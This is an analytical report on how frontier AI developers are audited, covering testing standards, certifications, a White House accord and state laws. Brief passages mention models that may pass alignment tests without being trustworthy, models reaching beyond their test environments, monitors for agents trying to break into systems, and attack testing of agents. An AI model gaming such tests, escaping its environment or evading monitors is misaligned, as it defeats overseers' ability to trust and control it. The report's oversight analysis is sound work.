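1. Decide why you are testing the model, and define exactly which ability you want to measure.
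2. Choose a test that measures that ability, is neither too easy nor too hard, and ideally has questions the model can't have seen in training.
3. Adjust the prompts and settings until the model performs as well as the purpose of the test requires, and record each change.
4. Run the test, track the results and look for bugs.
5. Compare the automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

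The third step is called capability elicitation, and skipping it can make a dangerous model look safe. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 20% of virology questions correctly when an evaluator asks each one once. It might get 60% if it can reason step by step and choose the best of several attempts. A determined attacker would use those techniques too, so 60% is closer to the figure that matters. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, although it thought the effect on its conclusions was probably small. An external testing standard gives an auditor grounds to object to such an omission.

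However, the guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. Those are the main sources of evidence for many safety claims. The guidance also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step, get a score of 60% and have no guidance on whether the developer should release the model.

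This division of labour is partly sensible, because scientists can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on how much risk society should accept, which isn't a purely scientific question. But developers can cite a respected testing standard in a way that implies it covers more than it does. For example, "We tested this model according to international best practice" is a claim about the method, and someone still has to say what result would have been unacceptable.

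### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union has the most developed outside standard for what a safety framework must contain. The *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Independent experts chosen by the Commission led the drafting over nine months. Developers didn't control the text, but they could influence it through several rounds of comments, as could civil society and other experts.

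Companies that sign the code must write a framework that is at least "state-of-the-art". It must set out tiers of risk, the criteria for accepting a risk, and the safeguards needed at each tier, and it must justify the criteria. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. That would make the word "expect" in Anthropic's policy easier to check, because readers could compare a dated forecast with what happened later. A company that updates its framework must record what it changed and why.

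However, each company still writes the tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. The code is like a rule requiring drivers to choose their own speed limits, explain their choices and record any changes. Such a rule prevents some abuses, because a driver who chose 200 km/h would have to defend it. But two companies could accept very different levels of risk and both follow the code, and an auditor could confirm that both complied without learning which model was safer.

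Regulators could make up for this by rejecting weak justifications, but they would need enough expert staff to argue with developers about them. The experts who led the drafting weren't sure the Commission had enough. They called for its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, and for pay and recruitment good enough to compete for leading researchers.

They also recommended reviewing the code at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. By comparison, Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The code can be updated less often because it contains few specific thresholds. If it set a numerical threshold for each risk, a two-year cycle could leave auditors checking for the dangers of models no longer in use.

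### Proposals for a standards body

*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of speed by proposing a permanent board to develop auditing methods and update them as AI changes. It argues that simply publishing more standards is harmful, because it produces inconsistent rules that soon go out of date and that people ignore.

Their main example is ChatGPT, which within a year moved to a more capable underlying model and then gained the ability to interpret and create images. A standard written for the text-only version would have missed some of the risks of the later versions. A model can also become more dangerous without changing. For example, a model that writes code may pose no biological risk until someone releases a powerful organism-design tool that it can operate.

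The board would have auditors examine how a company develops its models, including its data, management and safety culture, as well as the finished product. Manheim and colleagues compare this with inspections of medicines and nuclear power, where checking only the final result can't establish safety. They also want the people AI might harm to have a say in the standards, alongside developers and governments.

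The case against static standards is strong, but a static standard may still be better than none. An outdated list of tests is still useful for catching old problems, as long as auditors don't present it as complete. A standards board could also be slow, as FASB was when it struggled for a decade over stock options.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks in September 2026 about an industry organisation to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who proposed a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

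FINRA is a private body funded by its members, but brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, the SEC must approve most of its rules, and it can fine or expel members. Without similar powers and oversight, an AI version would look more like the part-time committees that FASB replaced. For example, its members might all prefer a threshold high enough that none of them has to delay a release.

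Elon Musk suggested that leading developers, including several from China, test one another's models instead. Rivals have the expertise and a good reason to look for faults. They also have a reason to exaggerate what they find, or to be lenient with a competitor that will soon test them. Few companies would give a rival the deep access that a thorough test needs.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that outside testing won't change companies' behaviour by itself. She wants standards for measurement, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, an obligation to fix the problems and clear responsibilities for each party. Only the first is about the standard. Even excellent thresholds could achieve little if developers could still release models that exceeded them.

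### Evidence first or provisional standards

Cotra considers it premature to talk of auditing the risk that people lose control of AI. She agrees that the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders, but she thinks nobody yet knows enough to write them. Researchers don't share an understanding of how large the risk is now, what each company is doing about it, or how well those efforts work. No company has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions.

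The measurements are also weak. Companies publish scores on tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the model trustworthy or only taught it to pass the tests. If AI soon starts to improve itself rapidly, an assessment of today's models might be a poor guide to the risk a few months later. Auditors using a standard based on these measurements could certify a model as safe when it isn't.

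That is why Cotra wants investigators to publish much more evidence first. Competitors are reluctant to share details privately, for legal and social reasons, so they learn from one another mainly through public reports. Scientists outside the AI companies would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less than the companies from faster progress, so Cotra expects them to push for standards that weigh safety and speed differently.

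The research threshold supports much of what she says. After eleven weeks of unusual access, METR's staff still weren't unanimous about how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Earlier in the year, METR had criticised the company's February argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). If a fixed external standard had used the same reasoning, auditors would have been checking for the wrong event.

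Developers are releasing models now, and they need some basis for deciding whether to release them. If outsiders wait for the science to mature, developers will use their own thresholds, which rest on the same immature science. Realistically, the standards will be provisional, and the choice is whether companies or someone else writes them. Anthropic itself suggests that independent bodies could review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards through voluntary arrangements until governments act.

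Provisional standards could also produce some of the evidence that Cotra wants. If an outside body required every leading developer to report its rate of progress twice a year, using the same index and baseline, the first results might be poor measures of danger, but they would be comparable. METR's estimate for Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and these reports would help researchers find out why.

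The accounting profession also set standards before it had a complete theory of fraud. After McKesson & Robbins, it required auditors to inspect inventory and write to customers, which solved a known problem and left many others for later. AI has known problems of this kind, such as filters that stop working without anyone noticing. Developers can be required to log when a filter is running and report every gap longer than an hour, even if no one has a theory of how an AI might seize power.

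People may forget that a standard is provisional. A company that passes will want to advertise it, and a government may write the test into law just as researchers discover its flaws. The body in charge could give each standard an expiry date, perhaps a year away, and require auditors to list the risks the standard doesn't cover. It could also prevent a new version from applying to a report that a developer has already started.

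Even that may not be enough for loss of control. If experts can't agree on what evidence would show that a model is safe, an auditor should be able to confirm which tests the developer ran but decline to give an opinion on whether the model is safe, as ISAE 3000 already allows when the criteria turn out to be unsuitable.

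## What the certificates held by AI companies establish

Many AI companies hold certificates from outside bodies, based on standards that the companies didn't write. In a list of its safety measures, Anthropic cites one of these certificates as independent validation of its "risk frameworks". But the most common certificates cover how a company organises its work or protects its customers' data, and none of them limits how dangerous a model's capabilities may be.

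### The chain behind a certificate

Several organisations stand behind a certificate. For ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, the process works like this:

1. Two international bodies, ISO and the IEC, publish the standard. Delegates from national standards bodies, some of whom work for technology companies, draft it in committee.
2. The company decides which parts of its business to put forward and hires a certification body to audit them.
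3. The certification body reviews the company's documents, then checks whether the company follows them in practice. If the company passes, it receives a certificate with a scope statement, which names the activities or products covered.
4. The certification body returns every year for a surveillance audit. The certificate expires after three years, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.
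5. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial.

The accreditation body mainly examines the certifier, not the AI company. For example, India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses its *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) to review a certifier's paperwork clause by clause.

The company chooses and pays its certification body. startiso's *Module 5*, a course for applicants, suggests requesting proposals from three to five certification bodies and comparing their prices. Accreditation gives certification bodies some reason not to compete by being lenient, but it may not be enough. Officially, Gujarat's pollution auditors also had to get new approval from the regulator every two years, but many still reported false readings.

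### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. It lists 38 controls in areas such as accountability, data, impact assessment and the life cycle of AI systems, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from the certified vendor 365agents.

A company doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. It assesses its own risks, selects the controls it thinks it needs and, in a document called the statement of applicability, explains why it left out any others. The auditors then interview staff and look at evidence such as risk assessments, minutes and training records. They check whether the company has a working system that fits the standard, not whether its products are safe.

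Like the EU's code of practice, the standard requires a company to assess its risks but lets it decide how much risk is acceptable. One developer might hold back any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, while another might release it once a senior manager had signed the impact assessment. If each followed its own policy and kept good records, both could receive the certificate.

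Microsoft's certificate covers two products, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Microsoft says the certificate gives customers additional assurance about how the company applies its Responsible AI Standard, which Microsoft wrote. PwC's assessments of Facebook similarly relied on Facebook's own criteria.

### What Anthropic's certificate covers

Anthropic (2025) announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Schellman, an American compliance firm, issued it, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits Schellman. The announcement lists four key elements of what the certificate validates. Here they are, line by line:

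| Anthropic's description, paraphrased | What the certificate supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and processes for building and releasing AI ethically, securely and accountably | Anthropic has such policies and works by them | Whether the policies are strict enough |
| Testing and monitoring to check that systems behave as intended | Anthropic has procedures for testing and monitoring | Which result would stop a release |
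| Measures to inform users and others | Anthropic has a process for deciding what to tell them | Whether a particular system card is accurate |
| Established roles, responsibilities and oversight | Anthropic has decided who is responsible for what | Whether those people make good decisions |

All four lines support process claims. The certificate is also modest evidence for the narrow compliance claim that Anthropic's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001. It provides almost no evidence for a capability claim, because the auditors don't need to test what a model can do.

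The second line gives a little support to claims about safeguards. Anthropic held the certificate in August 2026, when it disclosed the eleven-month classifier gap. A surveillance auditor who happened to sample that classifier's logs might have found the gap, but the standard doesn't require auditors to check that every filter ran every day.

The scope statement would show more precisely than the announcement which teams and products the auditors examined. Anthropic provides the certificate through its Trust Center. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives only the name of the standard and a date. Anthropic also lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API through which other companies use its models.

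Anyone relying on the certificate should therefore check whether its scope includes the training of new models and the models that only Anthropic's staff use. Some of the risks that worry evaluators most, such as automated research, arise inside the company before customers can use a model. The certificate's date matters less because it covers a management system, and the standard doesn't require a new certificate for each generation of models. Anthropic has released several generations since January 2025.

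### ISO/IEC 42006 and the certifiers

ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a set of rules for bodies that certify AI management systems, about six months after Anthropic announced its certificate. Before that, certifiers had only general rules, none specific to AI. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* page now lists the new standard among its accreditation requirements.

Some of the rules would have prohibited Arthur Andersen's arrangement with Enron. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not do their internal audits, even under another name, such as "inspection". But the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

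The rules on access resemble those on scope limitations in financial auditing. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client plans to withhold any relevant records, such as source code or raw data, as confidential. If the certifier decides it can't do an adequate audit without them, the audit can't go ahead until the two sides agree on access. This power is useful, but it depends on the client admitting what it is withholding. If the certifier decides it can do without the records, ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't require the certificate to mention them.

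Each auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI. The team must also understand the client's technology and business. These requirements are probably enough for judging whether a company follows its procedures, but a team could meet them without having anyone who can judge the quality of a test of a model's knowledge about pathogens. Until the end of 2027, team leaders may count experience of information security audits in place of experience of AI audits.

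ISO/IEC 42006 addresses one way companies could exaggerate what they have achieved. Every certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and must make clear that it doesn't authorise the company to label its products. A company can advertise its certified management system, but it can't put a mark on a model to suggest that the model is certified.

### SOC 2

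A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls over its systems and its customers' data. It isn't strictly a certificate, although companies often display it as one. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company decides whether to add the others. The company also describes its own system and designs the controls meant to meet the criteria.

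Suppose a company has a control that removes a departing employee's access within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountants check whether the control is well designed and in place on a given date. For a Type 2 report, they also test whether it worked over a period of months, for example by sampling people who left and checking when each lost access. This is real audit evidence, and a Type 2 report is more informative than a certificate that gives only a pass.

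OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes a Type 2 report that covers July 2025 to June 2026. The previous report ended in June 2025, so there is no gap between them. The new one includes every category except processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. There may be good reasons to leave that category out for a chatbot that gives different answers to the same question, but leaving it out means the accountants weren't asked for an opinion on whether the system's output is right.

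The scope also covers only some of OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products, including its API, and two government ones, but not the free version of ChatGPT. The company pays for the report, and only people with an account on the portal can read it. Accountants normally restrict SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the system to understand them, but this means the wider public can't see which tests failed.

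For AI safety, a SOC 2 report is most relevant to claims about security. A developer that can't control who has access to its systems can't easily stop someone from stealing a dangerous model. The report helps only if it covers the systems that store the model's weights.

In October 2026, the AICPA proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria. The public can comment until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the changes to cover AI. Public consultation makes the criteria harder for any one company to shape in its own favor, although the AICPA represents the accountants who sell SOC 2 reports.

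### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes much closer to testing what AI does. It is a standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as answering customers or editing code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, developed it with partners including the security organisation MITRE. The company being certified pays for the process and chooses which of its agents to submit.

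Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the certification process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the client's safeguards and helps to fix them. It then tests whether attacks make the agent leak data, invent facts, misuse its tools or produce harmful output. Finally, an auditor such as Schellman reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. AIUC repeats the tests at least quarterly, and certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

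Tests on that scale can reveal fairly rare failures. For example, 3,000 independent scenarios have about a 95% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts. But real attackers try new methods, so a clean result is weaker evidence about attacks that aren't in the test set. An agent can also become riskier between tests if its owner changes the model behind it.

AIUC-1 also has controls on catastrophic misuse, but they are loosely worded. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, companies must "implement or document" guardrails against it. Many agents run on another company's model, so a company seeking certification might meet this requirement by pointing to the model developer's safeguards. Outsiders would then have to rely on the developer's own claims about whether those safeguards work.

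The main weakness of AIUC-1 is that AIUC writes the standard with a group of security executives, helps clients prepare and also runs the tests. As Zeltser points out, AIUC accredits the auditors itself, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 have separate accreditors. ISO/IEC 42006 would not allow a certifier to advise a client on fixing gaps and then certify it. Schellman says it acts only as an assessor, which helps, but its assessment still depends partly on tests by AIUC, which worked on the fixes.

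AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. This could make it a stricter certifier, because an insurer that certifies a careless client may have to pay for the damage. But the strength of this incentive depends on the share of losses that AIUC or its partners carry, and no ordinary policy would cover the full cost of a catastrophe.

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced that they would offer SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. They present this as the first comprehensive, independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. The combination suits a bank about to let an agent handle customers' accounts, because SOC 2 covers the company's controls and AIUC-1 covers how the agent behaves. It is much less useful to someone worried about harm to people who aren't customers.

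Clients receive a report of about 100 pages with the certificate, according to an outline of Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1* interview with AIUC and Schellman. The public sees much less. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* (2026) names the company and the standard and describes the scheme in general terms.

Measured against the three requirements for an audit, the schemes have different strengths:

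| Scheme | Independence | Record access | External standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Partial: the client chooses and pays, but the certifier can't also be its consultant | Partial: auditors choose samples, within a scope the client sets | Partial: ISO sets the process, and the company decides how much risk to accept |
| SOC 2 | Partial: the client chooses and pays, but accountants' independence rules apply | Good within the scope, especially for Type 2 | Partial: the AICPA writes the criteria, and the company chooses categories and controls |
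| AIUC-1 | Weak: AIUC helps clients, tests them and accredits the auditors | Good for the agent's behaviour, weaker for the model behind it | Partial: the tests are specific, but the author of the standard earns money from certification |

### Breast implants and software compliance

In 2010, French inspectors found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had its implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification body, had approved PIP's quality system, and PIP needed that approval to sell the implants in the European Union.

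TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the evidence of unapproved gel before the inspectors arrived. In that period TÜV Rheinland didn't examine PIP's business records or have the implants tested. A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved gel.

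In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in that case that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take whatever steps were necessary once they had evidence of a problem. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company says PIP deceived it too. EU law now requires certifiers of such devices to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

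PIP's quality system looked sound in its documents, and TÜV Rheinland mostly checked those documents. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor is in a similar position, because the audit covers procedures and the client knows when the auditor is coming. AIUC-1 is better protected against this kind of failure because it requires product tests, though a company could still submit an agent with stronger safeguards than the one its customers use.

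Delve, a startup, sold software meant to speed up SOC 2 reports and certificates for ISO 27001, an information security standard. In March 2026, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), an anonymous investigation, accused the company of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions for auditors, who then approved them without real checks. The facts are still in dispute.

The investigation relied on a leaked spreadsheet. It found that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical and had the same grammatical errors, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Delve denied fabricating reports. Later that month, an employee gave the investigators internal screenshots and videos, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files* (2026).

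Auditors reuse templates, so some identical paragraphs would prove little, but the same errors in hundreds of reports suggest that nobody read them carefully. The allegation that drafts contained conclusions before the auditors had done any tests is much more serious, because it would mean that customers were relying on audits that never really happened. If the allegation is true, the reports were worthless however good the AICPA's criteria were.

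### Habits and records for later audits

The best argument for these certificates is that they get companies to keep records. An auditor in 2028 who wants to know whether a developer tested a model before releasing it in 2026 will need dated test results, approvals and logs. A company that expects a visit every year has a reason to keep them. Certification also forces a company to decide who is responsible for what, so a later auditor knows whom to interview.

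Each scheme can make the next one easier. ISO's rules allow a certifier of AI products to reuse an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid repeating tests. Sensiba, which audits against several of these standards, says companies with ISO/IEC 42001 have a head start on AIUC-1 because some of the controls overlap. AIUC-1 requires companies to keep logs of what their AI systems do, where the law and their contracts permit. A young company may well need a few years under such schemes before it could pass a stricter audit.

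This argument is convincing for companies that would otherwise keep poor records. It is weaker for records that staff write mainly to satisfy the certifier, since PIP also had its paperwork ready for every visit. Automatic logs are harder to tidy up afterwards than minutes or policies, and auditors can use them to answer more of the questions that matter for safety. A developer that wanted its certificate to help future auditors could extend the scope to model training and internal models, and keep its safeguards' operating logs for several years.

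## What laws and the White House accord require

ISO, the AICPA and AIUC can set terms only for companies that ask to be certified. A government can make an audit compulsory, but at the end of 2026 no US law in force required AI developers to have one. Illinois will be the first state to require one, starting in 2028. Until then, the main US commitment to outside audits is a short agreement between President Trump and six companies.

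### The accord's four layers

Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (SpaceX's AI division) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Apart from the signatures, the accord fits on one page. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its main demand, which is that each company set up "four layers of controls and audits":

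1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. The company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the same controls are "operating as intended".
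4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) connects the words about hacking to recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The third layer could catch some failures. Anthropic intended its classifier to run all the time, but part of it did not run for eleven months. An auditor who compared the operating logs with that intention would have had a definite discrepancy to report.

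### What the auditor clause leaves open

The accord requires the auditor to be independent but doesn't define "independent". It has no rules on fees, shares, consulting work or recent jobs, and nothing like the conflict-of-interest checklist in AEF-1, so a firm could design a developer's monitoring system in October and audit it in January. The accord also calls for an "auditor or evaluator", so a company can choose either an accounting firm or a research nonprofit, which would probably do very different work. It names no auditors either, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out.

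Avani Desai runs Schellman, the compliance firm that issued Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't specify who qualifies to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, defined criteria, and outside checks on the quality of their work. She also wants reports to state what the assessors left out, because customers may mistake a narrow favourable finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

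Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses, so rules of this kind would bring it business and might exclude some competitors. METR, for example, knows far more than most accounting firms about testing a model but might not meet a qualification designed around accreditation. Desai partly allows for this, saying that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Her main criticism doesn't depend on her motives, because anyone can check that the clause lacks the definitions.

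Another auditor, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, makes a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He argues that a credible market also keeps careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Roughly this kind of undercutting happened in Gujarat, where the usual fee was too low to pay for a proper audit.

The auditor clause doesn't mention access, so it gives the auditor no right to see test results, logs, unreleased models or minutes, or to question staff. An accounting firm that followed ISAE 3000 would have to refuse the work if it didn't have enough access, but the accord doesn't require the auditor to follow that or any other professional standard.

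The criterion is weaker still because the developer decides how a control is intended to work. Suppose two developers each monitor their AI agents for attempts to break into other systems (all numbers here are invented). One intends its monitor to catch 99% of attempts, and the other is content with 60%. If agents make 1,000 attempts at each company and both monitors operate as intended, the first misses 10 and the second misses 400. An honest auditor with full access would have to pass both.

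Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee, and no one is required to publish them. Under ISAE 3000, the audited company can't be the only intended user of an assurance report. An assessment seen only by the board would be useful to the directors, but customers and governments would still have to rely on the company's account of the findings.

### Deadlines and "morally binding" promises

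The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
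| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The auditors may arrive a month before there is a standard to audit against. If they help write it, they will later be judging their own work, but without their help the company will write it alone, since the commitment is to "minimum internal standards". As Stan notes, the auditors have no set date to finish, so a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31.

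The White House also described the auditor's job differently in December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". The September text specifies only an assessment of whether controls work. Monitoring would be a larger job and would require continuing access to the model. Until someone settles which description applies, a company could have only its controls assessed and let the public assume that its model's safety was being monitored.

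A company that misses these dates faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that breaks its promise could still face legal trouble under other laws. The FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about privacy, and a company that advertised an independent audit it never had might face a similar complaint. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

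### The case for a voluntary accord

The administration argues that the companies understand their models best and have shown that they can control themselves. Trump said it was hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse. He has also vowed not to "stifle" the technology. His adviser David Sacks says the companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

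Speed is a better argument for the accord than self-policing is. The accord gave six competitors about three months to hire auditors, while Illinois allowed about a year and a half from the signing of its law to the first audits. Congress is deadlocked, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had already made an earlier set of legislative proposals obsolete. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows for the measures to become law. Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord a start.

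The models' complexity is a weaker argument. If outsiders can't understand the models, the accord's own third layer is pointless, and METR's weeks inside Anthropic suggest that outsiders can learn a good deal. The agencies Trump listed can pursue criminals who misuse a model, but that does little to show whether a developer's safety claims are true. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

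Rapid technical change is a good reason not to write a detailed test of dangerous capabilities into a statute, but it matters much less for the rest of an audit. A rule that the auditor can't own shares in the developer, or that the developer must hand over its logs, wouldn't go out of date with the next model. The government could have put these rules into law and left the technical criteria to a body that can revise them.

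### The secret federal framework

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a framework for testing AI models before release. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before releasing it. In August, De Mooy (2026) reported in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. The administration had also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, to stop publishing its assessments.

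This arrangement has strengths that the accord lacks. The testers don't depend on the developer's fees, they have a month, which is longer than many evaluators get, and the government writes the criteria. But the testers don't tell the people who rely on safety claims what they found, so the process isn't an audit. De Mooy warns that companies may still be able to say a model completed the review. Customers would have no way to know what it had passed.

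Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the companies may not feel entirely free to refuse. In the weeks after the order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. De Mooy thinks developers probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying. The government is financially independent of the developers, but with that much discretion it might still favour or punish one of them for political reasons.

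Some secrecy is justified, because a published set of hacking tests would help developers train for them and might help attackers. De Mooy's answer comes from export controls, where the government has long published the thresholds that trigger a review and kept its methods classified. For AI, it could publish:

- which kinds of capability bring a model under review
- how long a review can last, with release as the default when time runs out
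- a fixed list of possible outcomes, each with written reasons for the developer
- yearly figures on how many models it reviewed and what happened to them

None of these would reveal a test question. Readers would still not know how the NSA tested a particular model, but they could find out whether the process ever stops one.

### State laws and the audits they dropped

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for the other state laws. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The duty to comply makes the company's own framework legally binding, so a developer that breaks it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's attorney general can bring the case. The developer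 can change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 doesn't require an audit. A company's framework must describe its approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks", and the company's report on a new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company that used none could say so and comply. The state receives incident reports and summaries of the company's risk assessments for models it uses internally, but has no general right to inspect the records behind them. The law protects whistleblowers and requires companies to keep unredacted copies of published documents for five years, which would help a later auditor.

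*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. The law is supposed to produce evidence in the meantime by trusting companies to design their own practices and letting government verify their claims. But it relies much more on trust than on verification, since the state mostly sees what companies report to it. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

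Earlier drafts would have gone further:

- California's SB 1047 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.
- The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* presented that version as building on a "trust, but verify" approach, but the audit duty was gone by the time the bill passed. Lobbying by the tech industry weakened the bill, according to Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.
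- An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also had a yearly audit, which legislators removed before they voted on it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's SB 53. Large developers must publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and higher for later ones. A new state office will oversee the developers, but New York doesn't require them to hire an auditor.

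Illinois kept the audit requirement that the other two states dropped. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. A company can't comply by explaining why it has no auditor. Since the big developers sell the same models everywhere, a thorough audit for Illinois could also be useful to people in other states. But Singer and colleagues describe the Illinois law as a framework similar to SB 53, which leaves companies to design their own risk practices. So an Illinois auditor will probably spend much of its time checking whether a developer followed a document the developer wrote.

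California is regulating AI auditors before it requires anyone to use them. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed laws that create a framework for "independent verification organizations" and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The governor's office calls these the first standards in the country for third-party AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The registry doesn't have to be fully running until 1 January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). Audits begin in Illinois a year earlier, so the first auditors there may have to start without it.

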